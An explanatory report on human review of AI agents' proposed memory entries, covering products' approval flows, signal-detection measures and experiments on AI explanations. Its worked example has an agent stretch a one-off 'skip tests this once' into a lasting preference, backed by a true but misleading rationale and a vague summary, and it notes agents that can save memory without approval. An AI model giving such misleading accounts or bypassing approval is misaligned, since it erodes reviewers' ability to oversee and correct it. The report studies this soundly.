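# How an AI agent's own rationales and summaries affect human approval of its proposed memories

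## What a reviewer sees when an agent proposes a memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a web browser. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so a program has to give it any information it needs from earlier sessions as text. An agent's long-term memory is the store that holds this text between sessions. Some agents add to the store on their own. Others first ask a person to approve the new note, and often include a reason for saving it or a short description of it. The agent's words may help the person judge the note, but they may also just make it easier to approve.

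*Persistent Memory*, a manual page for Nous Research's Hermes agent, describes two small files that Hermes keeps, one for notes about the working environment (at most 2,200 characters) and one for a profile of the user (at most 1,375). At the start of every session, Hermes copies both into the system prompt, the text the model receives before anything the user types. One sample line reads "User prefers concise responses, dislikes verbose explanations". The line has no date and no record of what the user typed, and the model receives it every session until somebody removes it.

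Who writes these notes varies. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, distinguishes fixed rules (a summary after every so many turns, say), systems in which the model calls a save function when it judges something worth keeping, and systems whose developers have trained the model to manage its own store. Du also writes the arrangement as a loop. At step *t* the agent's action is

$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$

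where $\pi$ is the model's way of choosing actions, $x_t$ is the new input, $R(M_t, x_t)$ is what the agent reads from its memory $M_t$, and $g_t$ stands for its current goals. The memory then changes:

$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$

Here $U$ is the procedure that updates the store, $o_t$ is the feedback from the environment and $r_t$ is any reward signal. The agent's memory influences its actions, which in turn influence its memory, which is why, as Du remarks, a single bad write can keep polluting the store long afterwards. A user can see a wrong answer in a chat and object immediately, but a wrong note affects later sessions, where the conversation behind it is out of sight and nobody may think to look for it.

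### From draft to decision

Augment Code, which makes a coding agent, added an approval step for memories in September 2025. According to the company's *How we built Memory Review* (2025), the agent had previously saved notes automatically without showing them to users. Users who wanted to audit the notes had to open the raw file from time to time, and poor notes piled up.

In the new flow, the agent drafts a note when it finds something during ordinary work that seems worth keeping, such as a long-term project goal or a decision made during debugging. The summary at the end of the agent's turn then shows a button labeled "1 Pending Memory". Clicking it opens a review screen inside the chat panel. There the user can approve the note, which adds it to that workspace's long-term memory; edit its wording before saving it; or discard it. The agent then continues working with whatever the user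 saved.

In this report, a memory entry is the exact text that goes into the store and that the agent reads in later sessions. A proposal is an entry that still awaits a person's decision, together with any text shown with it on the screen. The reviewer is the person who approves, edits or rejects the proposal.

Augment Code says its main difficulty was showing memories to users without interrupting their work, so it kept the review step light. The reviewer is therefore busy with something else and first sees a count of pending notes, not their content. Augment Code's *Agent Memory Review* (2025), the release note for the feature, recommends it to "power users" who want to curate the store for accuracy. Neither announcement explains what happens to a draft that nobody opens or reports how many proposals users approve, edit or discard.

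Agno, a software framework for building agents, handles the same step without a review screen. In its "propose mode", the agent suggests a lesson in the chat and the user replies there. In the worked example in Agno's *Learned Knowledge*, a user describes losing two hours to a networking problem with Docker (a tool for running programs in isolated containers), then confirms, "Yes, please save that. It would be helpful." In a later session, the same user reports fixing a bug by restarting the computer, and declines to have this saved because it isn't generally useful. Agno's *Learning Modes* warns that only the instructions in the system prompt keep the agent from saving before the user agrees. The save function is always available, so an agent that ignores its instructions can save without approval. Even when the user does agree, the agent supplies the text to store only afterward, when it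 calls the save function, and nothing in the code forces that text to match the description the user approved in the chat.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced approvals in July 2025. Its release notes for version 1.2, *Agent Planning, Better Context & Faster Tab*, mention "user approvals for background-generated memories" and say that they are meant to preserve trust. According to Cursor's documentation, a second model observed the user's conversations and extracted notes from them in the background, so the reviewer could see a note from a model they had never talked to. In the forum thread *Memories on start up?*, a user describes a pop-up that appeared in the bottom left corner of the window as the editor opened, with a description of the memory and a choice to accept or deny it. The user clicked accept but could not explain afterwards why the pop-up had appeared. Another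 participant reproduced the fault and found that the review screen appeared whenever a window opened, when it should have appeared as the agent created the memory. In that version, at least, some people were reviewing notes outside the conversations that had produced them.

What remains of these features is partly unclear. Agno still documents propose mode, with the same warning, but accounts of Cursor's memory feature conflict. A reply in *Memories not showing* says the whole feature was removed in version 2.1.17, and a reply in *Are my memories gone?* (2025) calls the removal intentional and advises the user to export the notes into Rules, Cursor's files of standing instructions. But a reply in *Memory tool dissapeared*, a thread about a January 2026 build, says that only the management screen was removed and that the feature still works. The user who had asked was unconvinced because the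 agent kept saying it had no such tool. In *Can't clear memories*, about a December 2025 build, another user found the agent still listing 32 memories and could find no way to delete them. Under either account, users had lost the screen where they could see what the agent had stored.

Augment Code has moved towards a looser process in its newer platform, Cosmos. Augment Code's *Memory* explains that in interactive sessions, the agent announces when it has remembered something so that the user can correct or veto it. A memory no longer waits for approval, so the user has to notice an unwanted one and object. It is unclear whether the editor extension still has Memory Review. As of November 2025, Augment Code's *Using Agent* lists the ways notes enter the store, including automatic saving, but doesn't mention a review step.

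Hermes has a setting that requires approval in advance, but it is off by default. When it is on and the user is working at the command line, the agent asks for approval immediately. Notes from elsewhere, such as a messaging app or the automatic review that Hermes runs after a turn, stay in a queue until the user asks to see it.

### Entry, rationale, summary and source

Suppose a developer is about to release a change and types "skip the integration tests this once, staging is down". Integration tests run several parts of a system together, and staging is a copy of the live system where the team tries changes first. The agent skips the tests, then proposes the entry "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying". The reviewer sees the entry under the heading "Saved a testing preference", with a reason beside it, "You asked me to skip them today, and remembering this will save you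 time".

The source excerpt is the verbatim text or tool output from which the agent drew the entry, in this case the developer's own sentence. The paraphrase is the agent's rewording of that sentence in the entry. The rationale is the stated reason for saving the entry. The heading is a summary, which is the agent's description of the entry and which a program may show beside the entry or instead of it. The paraphrase is stored with the entry and affects later sessions, while the summary influences the reviewer and is usually not kept.

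Of the products with a documented review step, Automation Anywhere's office automation software comes closest to showing reviewers the evidence for a proposed memory. The company instructs reviewers to check the memory's content, the original message that triggered it and a confidence score. A sample record in its technical reference pairs the message "Please keep answers short and technical" with the entry "User prefers concise technical answers" and a score of 0.92. The system has turned a request from one conversation into a lasting preference, but a reviewer who sees both sentences can notice the change and decide whether to approve it.

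| Product | Entry | Rationale | Summary | Source excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment Code, Memory Review | Yes, and the user can edit it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agno, propose mode | Not guaranteed; the agent describes the lesson in chat | Depends on what the model writes | The chat message may amount to one | No set place for one, though the user's message may still be in the chat |
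| Cursor 1.2 | Users could edit it before use | Not stated | One user recalls a "description of the memory" | Not stated |
| Nous Research, Hermes with approval on | Yes, in full at the command line | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Automation Anywhere | Yes | A confidence score; no reason listed | Not stated | Yes |

Reviewers may still see a rationale where the rationale column has a gap, because a model that proposes a note in conversation may well add one unasked. Some memory systems also record a reason with every note, although no person has to approve the note. GitHub (2026) describes a memory for its Copilot coding agents in which each note has a subject, a fact, citations to particular lines of code, and a reason. In GitHub's example, the fact is that a version number must match in three places, and the reason is that the integration can otherwise fail or show subtle bugs.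 The research system in *SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also records a rationale for every change to memory, and it keeps the full transcript of the conversations in a separate store that the agent cannot alter. A developer with records like these could add a rationale to an approval screen with little extra work, and could also take the source excerpt from SelfMem's transcript.

In GitHub's system, the agent itself checks a note's cited lines of code before relying on it. When GitHub planted false notes with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes. This works because the code is still available. A remark about staging being down leaves no trace in the code, so if nobody has kept the conversation, there is nothing to contradict the entry about integration tests.

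### Why the rationale does not support the entry

The first half of the rationale, "You asked me to skip them today", is true, and the developer will remember making the request. But it shows only that the developer asked to skip the tests that day. Treating the request as a standing preference means ignoring "this once" and "staging is down", which suggest the opposite. A developer who says "this once" is making an exception and presumably runs the tests the rest of the time.

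The second half, about saving time, describes the note's usefulness and has no bearing on whether it is correct. Any note that led the agent to skip a step would save time. The rationale as a whole also doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the entry would be right. The agent could have offered the same rationale if the developer had typed "I never bother with integration tests before a deploy, skip them".

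The summary, "Saved a testing preference", is worse because it leaves out what the preference is, so a reviewer who reads only that line has nothing to disagree with. It also presupposes that there is a preference, which is the point in doubt, and its past tense suggests the matter is settled when the entry still awaits a decision.

An informed reviewer would discard this proposal. Nous Research lists one-off debugging context among the things Hermes should not save, and a staging outage is similar. If the reviewer approves the proposal, the agent may skip the integration tests the next time the developer deploys, even though staging is working normally. Skipped tests produce no failure message, so the omission is easy to miss. After a few such deployments, the record would seem to support the entry, as in Du's loop, because it would show the user regularly releasing without integration tests.

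If the original sentence is on the screen, the developer can see within a few seconds that the proposed memory omits "this once." The developer wrote that sentence and may remember it without help. But the proposal may appear the next morning, in the middle of other work, with a true statement and a plausible benefit next to the approval button. This accompanying text might help reviewers notice the omission, or it might only make them more likely to approve. Counting approvals would not show which, because reviewers might be approving more faulty entries along with the sound ones.

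## How to tell more accurate approval from more frequent approval

A proposed memory may be sound or faulty, and the reviewer may approve or reject it, so a review has four possible outcomes. A proposal is sound if an informed reviewer with time to check would approve it, and faulty if that reviewer would reject or correct it. Rejecting a sound proposal deprives the agent of something useful. Approving a faulty one stores an error and is an example of overreliance, the usual term for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An edit to a faulty proposal counts as a rejection if it removes the fault and as an approval if it doesn't.

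The approval rate is the share of all proposals that the reviewer approves, so it counts approvals of sound and faulty proposals together. Two other rates separate them: *H*, the share of sound proposals that the reviewer approves, and *F*, the share of faulty proposals that the reviewer approves. If a rationale raises *H* and lowers *F*, it has helped. Often, though, both will rise, and then it takes some arithmetic to tell whether the reviewer has become better at judging proposals or just more willing to approve them.

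### Discrimination and response bias

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Applying it to memory review means assuming that each proposal gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that it is sound. Sound proposals tend to leave stronger impressions than faulty ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer approves a proposal when the strength of the impression is above some threshold.

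A rationale could improve discrimination by moving the two ranges further apart, which would make faulty proposals easier to spot. It could instead lead the reviewer to approve proposals on weaker impressions, which changes only the response bias, the general readiness to approve. A rationale that makes every proposal look equally more convincing has the same effect as lowering the threshold for approval.

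*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas. With *F* for the share of faulty proposals approved, they are

$d' = z(H) - z(F)$

$c = -\frac{1}{2}\,(z(H) + z(F))$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The measure of discrimination, $d'$, is zero for a reviewer who approves faulty proposals as often as sound ones. The measure of bias, $c$, is negative for a reviewer who leans towards approval and positive for one who leans towards rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same measures for people deciding whether to accept an AI system's advice, a task similar to reviewing memories.

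### A hundred proposals

In this invented example, an agent makes 100 proposals, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and a team tries three versions of the approval screen on comparable reviewers.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved (of 80) | 68 | 76 | 72 |
| Faulty proposals approved (of 20) | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 89% | 76% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 83 | 88 |
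| Faulty share of what enters the store | 10.5% | 14.6% | 5.3% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.29 | 1.26 | 2.12 |
| Response bias, $c$ | −0.39 | −1.02 | −0.22 |

Cases A and C both have a 76% approval rate, but half as many faulty entries get through in case C. A team that logged only approvals would conclude that the new screen had made no difference.

Case B has more correct decisions than case A (83 compared with 80), but discrimination has not improved. In standard deviations, the rise in *H* from 85% to 95% is about as large as the rise in *F* from 40% to 65%, roughly 0.6 in each case, which is what a lower threshold for approval would produce. Correct decisions increase because reviewers approve more of both the sound and the faulty memories, and most of the proposed memories are sound. The share of faulty entries in the store also rises, from about one in ten to one in seven.

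The gain also depends on the share of proposals that are faulty. If half had been faulty, reviewers with the same *H* and *F* would have made 72.5 correct decisions per hundred in case A and 65 in case B.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general point. They take a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all and who follows a share *A* of them. If the AI system is right with frequency *p*, the expected accuracy is

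$(1-p) + (2p-1)\,A$

which rises with *A* whenever *p* is above one half. With 80% sound proposals, a reviewer who approved at random would be right 50% of the time when approving half, 74% when approving nine in ten, and 80% when approving everything. The last figure equals case A's score, so by accuracy alone the reviewers in case A might as well not have read anything.

Schoeffer and colleagues also show why accuracy cannot replace a measure of behavior. In one hypothetical case, an AI system is right 70% of the time, and people who blindly follow half its recommendations are right 50% of the time. One kind of explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the recommendations and another leads them to follow 90%, but both raise their accuracy to 60%. In a real example of the second pattern, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that accuracy in judging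 used-car prices rose from 61.8% to 66.9% mainly because people agreed with the AI system more often, whether or not it was right.

### When one error costs more than the other

Counting correct decisions gives equal weight to rejecting a sound entry and approving a faulty one, but for memory these errors are rarely equally bad. If the reviewer rejects "User prefers concise responses", the user may have to repeat the request, whereas the agent may act for months on a wrongly approved entry about skipping integration tests.

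Suppose rejecting a sound entry carries a penalty of 1 and storing a faulty entry carries a penalty of *k*. The total penalties in the three cases are then 12 + 8*k*, 4 + 13*k* and 8 + 4*k*. For comparison, with no reviewer, approving everything gives a penalty of 20*k* and rejecting everything gives 80.

| Cost of a stored faulty entry (*k*) | Case A | Case B | Case C | Approve all | Reject all |
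|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14 | 7.25 | 9 | 5 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 52 | 69 | 28 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 92 | 134 | 48 | 200 | 80 |

Case B beats case A only when *k* is below 1.6, and beats case C only when *k* is below about 0.44, where approving everything is better still. So if the team can use case C's screen, case B is never the best choice. When *k* is above 8.5, the reviewers in case A do more harm than rejecting every proposed memory would.

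The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a reviewer whose discrimination is fixed. With four sound proposals to every faulty one, the cost is lowest at

$c^* = \ln(k/4)\,/\,d'$

For a reviewer with the discrimination of case A who treats both kinds of error as equally bad, this comes to about −1.07, close to the bias in case B. A reviewer who wanted only to maximize correct decisions would be right to approve that readily. At *k* = 4 the best threshold is neutral, and above that the reviewer should lean towards rejection. Whether a strong readiness to approve is a mistake therefore depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Better discrimination helps at every value of *k*, provided the threshold is set suitably.

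In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) include the consequences of errors in their measure of reliance. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information, and with a baseline that always follows either the AI system or the person's own judgment, whichever gives better results. They divide people's shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

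On the invented numbers, this split can show discrimination loss halving from case A to case B although $d'$ has not improved. Suppose the screen holds enough information to sort the proposals perfectly, and both kinds of error count equally. A reviewer who had to approve exactly 76 proposals would make at least 4 errors. Case A has 20, so its discrimination loss is 16. A reviewer who had to approve 89 would make at least 9 errors, and case B has 17, so its discrimination loss is 8. The loss is smaller in case B because a reviewer who rejects only 11 proposals has few rejections to get wrong. Guo and colleagues' measure shows how much a reviewer could gain by choosing better at the present approval rate. A team that wants to know whether a rationale has made faults easier to see still needs *H*, *F* and $d'$.

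### Measures from research on reliance

Most experiments on AI advice do not report $d'$. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI systems appropriately. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported an "agreement fraction" and eight reported a "switch fraction". *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the system's, which in memory review is the approval rate. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then switched to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither fraction accounts for whether the system was right.

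Other studies separate the cases. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often people chose the system's answer when it was correct, which corresponds to *H*. It also reports an error recovery rate, the share of the system's wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one. In a puzzle with several possible answers, this is a stricter test than rejection, since a person can reject one wrong answer and pick another. Memory review has a similar distinction. Discarding "User prefers to skip integration tests before deploying" keeps an error out, while changing it to "On one occasion, skipped integration tests because staging was down" also makes the memory accurate, though it may still be useless.

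The most developed proposal comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They object that when a person accepts correct advice, nobody can tell whether the advice made a difference or the person already thought the same. Their method therefore asks for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards. From the two decisions they compute

relative AI reliance = (wrong at first, then right after correct advice) / (wrong at first, advice correct)

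relative self-reliance = (right at first, still right after wrong advice) / (right at first, advice wrong)

Schemmer and colleagues call the pair "appropriateness of reliance". Each part ranges from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to change their mind would score 1 on both.

In the invented example, suppose the reviewers first see each entry alone and decide as in case A, then see the rationale and revise their decisions so that the totals match case B. If every change is from rejection to approval, the reviewers approve 8 of the 12 sound proposals they had wrongly rejected, so relative AI reliance is 67%. They still reject 7 of the 12 faulty proposals they had rightly rejected, so relative self-reliance is 58%. The 8 faulty proposals they approved from the start count toward neither figure, because the reviewers never disagreed with the agent about them. Schemmer and colleagues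 leave such cases out to isolate the influence of advice, but a faulty entry does the same damage in the store whether or not the rationale persuaded the reviewers to approve it.

Requiring a first decision on the bare entry also causes practical problems. Raees and Papangelis report that 20 of 22 studies collected a first decision, but none of the documented memory features includes this step. Schoeffer and colleagues remark that people who have already committed themselves may stick to their first answer. Asking for a first decision might make reviewers read the entry more carefully than they otherwise would, which would hide part of the effect under study.

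### Planting faulty proposals

A team could tell more accurate approval from more frequent approval by comparing groups of reviewers who see the same entries with different text around them. It would start with a set of conversations and the entries an agent drew from them, and it would need to know which entries were faulty. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists controlled studies with planted errors among the ways to measure whether people accept fluent output because it is correct or because it is well written.

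For memory, the planted faults should resemble those an agent makes on its own. One entry might drop a qualifier such as "this once", another might turn a remark about one project into a rule for all of them, and a third might attribute to the user something that came from a web page. If the team alters entries itself, it knows exactly what is wrong with them, but they may look artificial. It could instead choose from mistakes the agent really made. Cohen and colleagues did this with puzzle answers, leaving the systems' answers unaltered and picking puzzles so that each group saw six correct answers and four wrong ones. For memory entries, this would tend to miss any faults that the people compiling the set had overlooked.

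Each entry would then appear in several versions, either alone or with the agent's rationale, a summary, or the source excerpt. The researcher would randomly assign which reviewer sees which version, so that no version gets the easier entries. The agent should write all the rationales from the same instructions, because if a researcher writes the ones for the planted entries, reviewers may learn to spot the researcher's style. A version with neutral text of similar length would also help, because any extra text could slow reviewers down or make the screen look more thorough.

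Augment Code's reviewers are in the middle of other work, so a test in which people do nothing but review would probably overstate their vigilance. A test in which every fifth proposal is faulty would probably overstate it too, if faults are much rarer in daily use. A team could instead mix a few planted proposals into real work, provided that the reviewers have agreed to this in advance and the software keeps the planted proposals out of the live store even when they are approved. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording whether people check what they accept. For memory, this could mean logging how often reviewers open the original conversation, which would help to explain a change in *F*.

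With only a few planted proposals per person, a reviewer may reject every faulty one. *F* is then zero, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding one half to the count of approvals and one to the total. Zero approvals out of five then becomes 0.5 out of 6, or about 8%, which has a finite *z*.

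No formula makes up for a small sample. With 80 sound and 20 faulty proposals in each case, the difference between $d'$ values of 1.29 and 2.12 is only about 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual test. Adding more sound proposals would help little, because the main limit is the number of faulty ones. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge 16 cars each, 3,840 decisions in all, and calculated that they could reliably detect a change in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points. The three-point difference between cases A and B would have been too small for them to detect reliably. A team testing memory review would need many reviewers, and should report *H* and *F* separately, with their margins of error, alongside any single score.

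### What makes a memory faulty

All these measures work only if somebody can sort the proposals into sound and faulty. This is easy for some entries, because the code shows whether a version number has to match in three places, and the transcript shows whether the user said "this once".

Accuracy is harder to judge for memories about preferences. Only the user can say what they prefer, and the user is often also the reviewer, so the test needs a standard that does not come from the approval decision being studied. An entry can also be partly right. For example, "User prefers concise responses" may be true for questions about code but not for explanations of a new subject. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the same problem about language models generally, noting that people may accept one part of an output and doubt another, which a single yes or no does not record. Preferences may also change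 over time. Someone who wanted short replies during a busy week may want long ones the next.

Whether a lesson is worth saving depends on what happens later. In Agno's example, the user who declined to save a restart as a bug fix was making a prediction, and another competent developer could have predicted the opposite.

For open-ended uses, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether the person achieved what they wanted, assessed days or weeks later if necessary. This has some appeal for memory, because an entry's value depends on what the agent does with it. But rejected proposals have no outcome to examine, and a harmful entry can look harmless for a long time, as the one about integration tests would until a release broke. A team could partly address these problems by running the same later tasks with and without the entry and asking the user which result is better.

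A team can get labels with less work by showing the user the entry and the full conversation again, away from other work and without the agent's rationale, and asking a second person who knows the project to judge the entry separately. If the two agree, the team can use their judgment as the label. It could leave disputed entries out of the calculation of $d'$ and report approvals of them separately. Dropping these entries altogether would make the test easier than real review and might remove the proposals that a rationale influences most, because reviewers are least sure about those.

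## What experiments found when AI output came with reasons

In experiments on other tasks, researchers gave some participants only an AI system's recommendation and gave others the same recommendation with reasons. The researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. Participants screened competition entries, predicted students' grades or diagnosed skin conditions, and none approved memories. The same measures still apply, but *H* is now the share of right recommendations that people follow, and *F* is the share of wrong ones that they follow.

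In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), which started this line of work, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was right, so both *H* and *F* rose.

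Around 2022, AI explanations were often lists of the factors that most influenced a prediction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments) by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, which found that such explanations often do not improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. Language models write their reasons as prose, as an agent does when it argues for saving a note, and experiments since 2024 have mostly tested reasons of this kind.

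### Screening competition entries

MIT Solve, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early version of a study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment on 48 submissions to the program's 2024 health equity challenge. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided whether submissions were good enough for the next round. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, recommended passing or failing each one. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons.

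The experiment produced 3,002 decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. The abstract of a working paper from the same year, reposted by the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, gives the increase as 19 percentage points. Both figures compare screeners who had either kind of AI help with screeners who had none, so they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, puts agreement at 54% for unaided screeners, who could match GPT-4 only by coincidence, and at roughly 75% in both AI conditions. If those second-hand figures are right, most of the increase came from seeing a recommendation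 at all.

The reasons mattered in a narrower set of cases. In the early version, when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a subjective criterion, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they also saw its reasons. The reasons made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a submission, or failing it on an objective criterion (one based on measurable facts). Experts and non-experts responded alike.

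In every version that compares decision quality, adding reasons to the recommendations brought no improvement. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI at all. Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening was better with either kind of recommendation than without AI. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version in which bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not".

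The two statements may differ less than they seem to. A modest gain can be statistically significant under one measure of quality but not another, even when the underlying decisions are the same. The newest version deserves more weight as the researchers' current view, but a result that changes between versions is weak evidence either that reasons cancel the benefit of AI advice or that they leave it intact.

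The newest version gives more detail about which errors increased. According to Wright, screeners who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more submissions that an expert panel thought should advance. Okoone adds that they also let through fewer weak submissions. The simplest explanation for one kind of error rising while the other fell is that the screeners became more willing to reject. They need not have become worse at telling good submissions from bad.

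Lane and colleagues also suggest, in the passage Wright quotes, that the reasons suppress "productive overrides", cases in which a person rightly goes against the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The early data on mouse clicks support this less clearly. Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a submission on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had the reasons. Lane and colleagues report that with subjective grounds, more clicking went with more agreement, particularly when screeners had only the recommendation. So some screeners may have used the reasons as a list of things to check. But the screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted a recommendation may have looked harder at it.

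GPT-4's reasons had the most influence when they supported rejection, which complicates applying the result to memory, because an agent that proposes an entry is nearly always arguing for approval. The abstracts also don't describe any of these comparisons as preregistered, which would mean that the researchers had recorded their hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. This matters most for the 12-point effect, which appears only when the recommendations are divided by type.

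### Predicting grades and incomes

Marusich and colleagues did preregister their hypotheses. They recruited 320 people online and gave each one 20 cases to judge from a short table of facts. Half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, and half predicted whether a person in old census data earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters of the time for incomes.

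A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete, which makes it more likely that they read it. After each answer, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, increase the share of predictions people followed, and weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between the four conditions (*p* = 0.44) and no substantial effect on the link between confidence and accuracy. The share of predictions people followed did differ (*p* = 0.03). It was clearly higher with neutral explanations than with the bare prediction. The increase was borderline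 with persuasive explanations and tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

This is relevant because an agent's rationale usually reads more like the neutral text than like a sales pitch, as the one about integration tests did. Removing enthusiastic wording from an agent's rationales may therefore not remove their influence.

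An exploratory analysis, not part of the registered plan, split the cases by whether GPT-4o was right. When people saw only the prediction, they followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, they followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations made people less discerning.

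*F* evidently rose, but it is less certain that discrimination got worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that people follow 85% of right predictions (*H*) and 60% of wrong ones (*F*), and that explanations add five points to each. The rise in *F* is a real harm, but $d'$ also rises slightly, from 0.78 to 0.90, because going from 85% to 90% is a larger step in standard deviations than going from 60% to 65%. To show worse discrimination, *F* would have to rise by clearly more than *H* on that scale, and the paper does not report $d'$.

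The unchanged accuracy is also inconclusive. If a system is right 70% of the time and people follow it five percentage points more often regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy should rise by only two points, which is easy to miss with 80 people in each condition. The preregistered tests show only that neutral explanations made people follow the AI more and that no style of explanation visibly improved accuracy.

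Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people did better than the AI predictions they saw. They found 24 of 80 with bare predictions, 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with persuasive ones and 19 with extremely persuasive ones, and the differences were not significant. People took longest to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations, so rushing does not explain their failure to improve.

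Participants in this experiment learned after every case whether the AI had misled them. Memory reviewers lack this feedback and may not learn for months that an entry they approved was faulty. The feedback could have taught participants to discount the explanations, in which case the effect on people without feedback would be larger.

In a randomized experiment reported in *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model analyzed how each feature of a case might have contributed to an AI recommendation. This analysis also did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether they saw it one feature at a time or all at once.

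### Diagnosing moles from photographs

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates right from wrong AI advice most clearly. The study tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published the journal version in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, as cited in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, and published accounts of the journal version describe the same main pattern.

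Lay participants judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was a harmless nevus or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. All participants who received AI help saw the system's prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

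AI help raised the lay participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The first three columns of figures in the table are the changes Xu and colleagues report, in percentage points. The last two are calculated from those changes, assuming that every group began at 69.7% both on the photographs the AI got right and on those it got wrong.

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Accuracy overall | $d'$ | $c$ |
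|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 0.91 | −0.33 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 0.92 | −0.35 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 0.92 | −0.50 |

Because there are only two possible answers, people who lose accuracy when the AI is wrong are agreeing with it more, so the third column is the rise in *F* with its sign reversed. From the top row to the bottom, people followed the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Discrimination hardly changes, while the bias towards agreeing with the AI grows steadily.

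The assumption about starting accuracy could be wrong, since photographs that confuse an AI system may confuse people too. If participants' starting accuracy on those photographs had been only 60%, with the overall average unchanged, $d'$ would be 0.73 with confidence only and 0.76 with a written explanation. At 80%, the values would be 1.11 and 1.10. Either way, the written explanation changes the threshold but barely changes discrimination.

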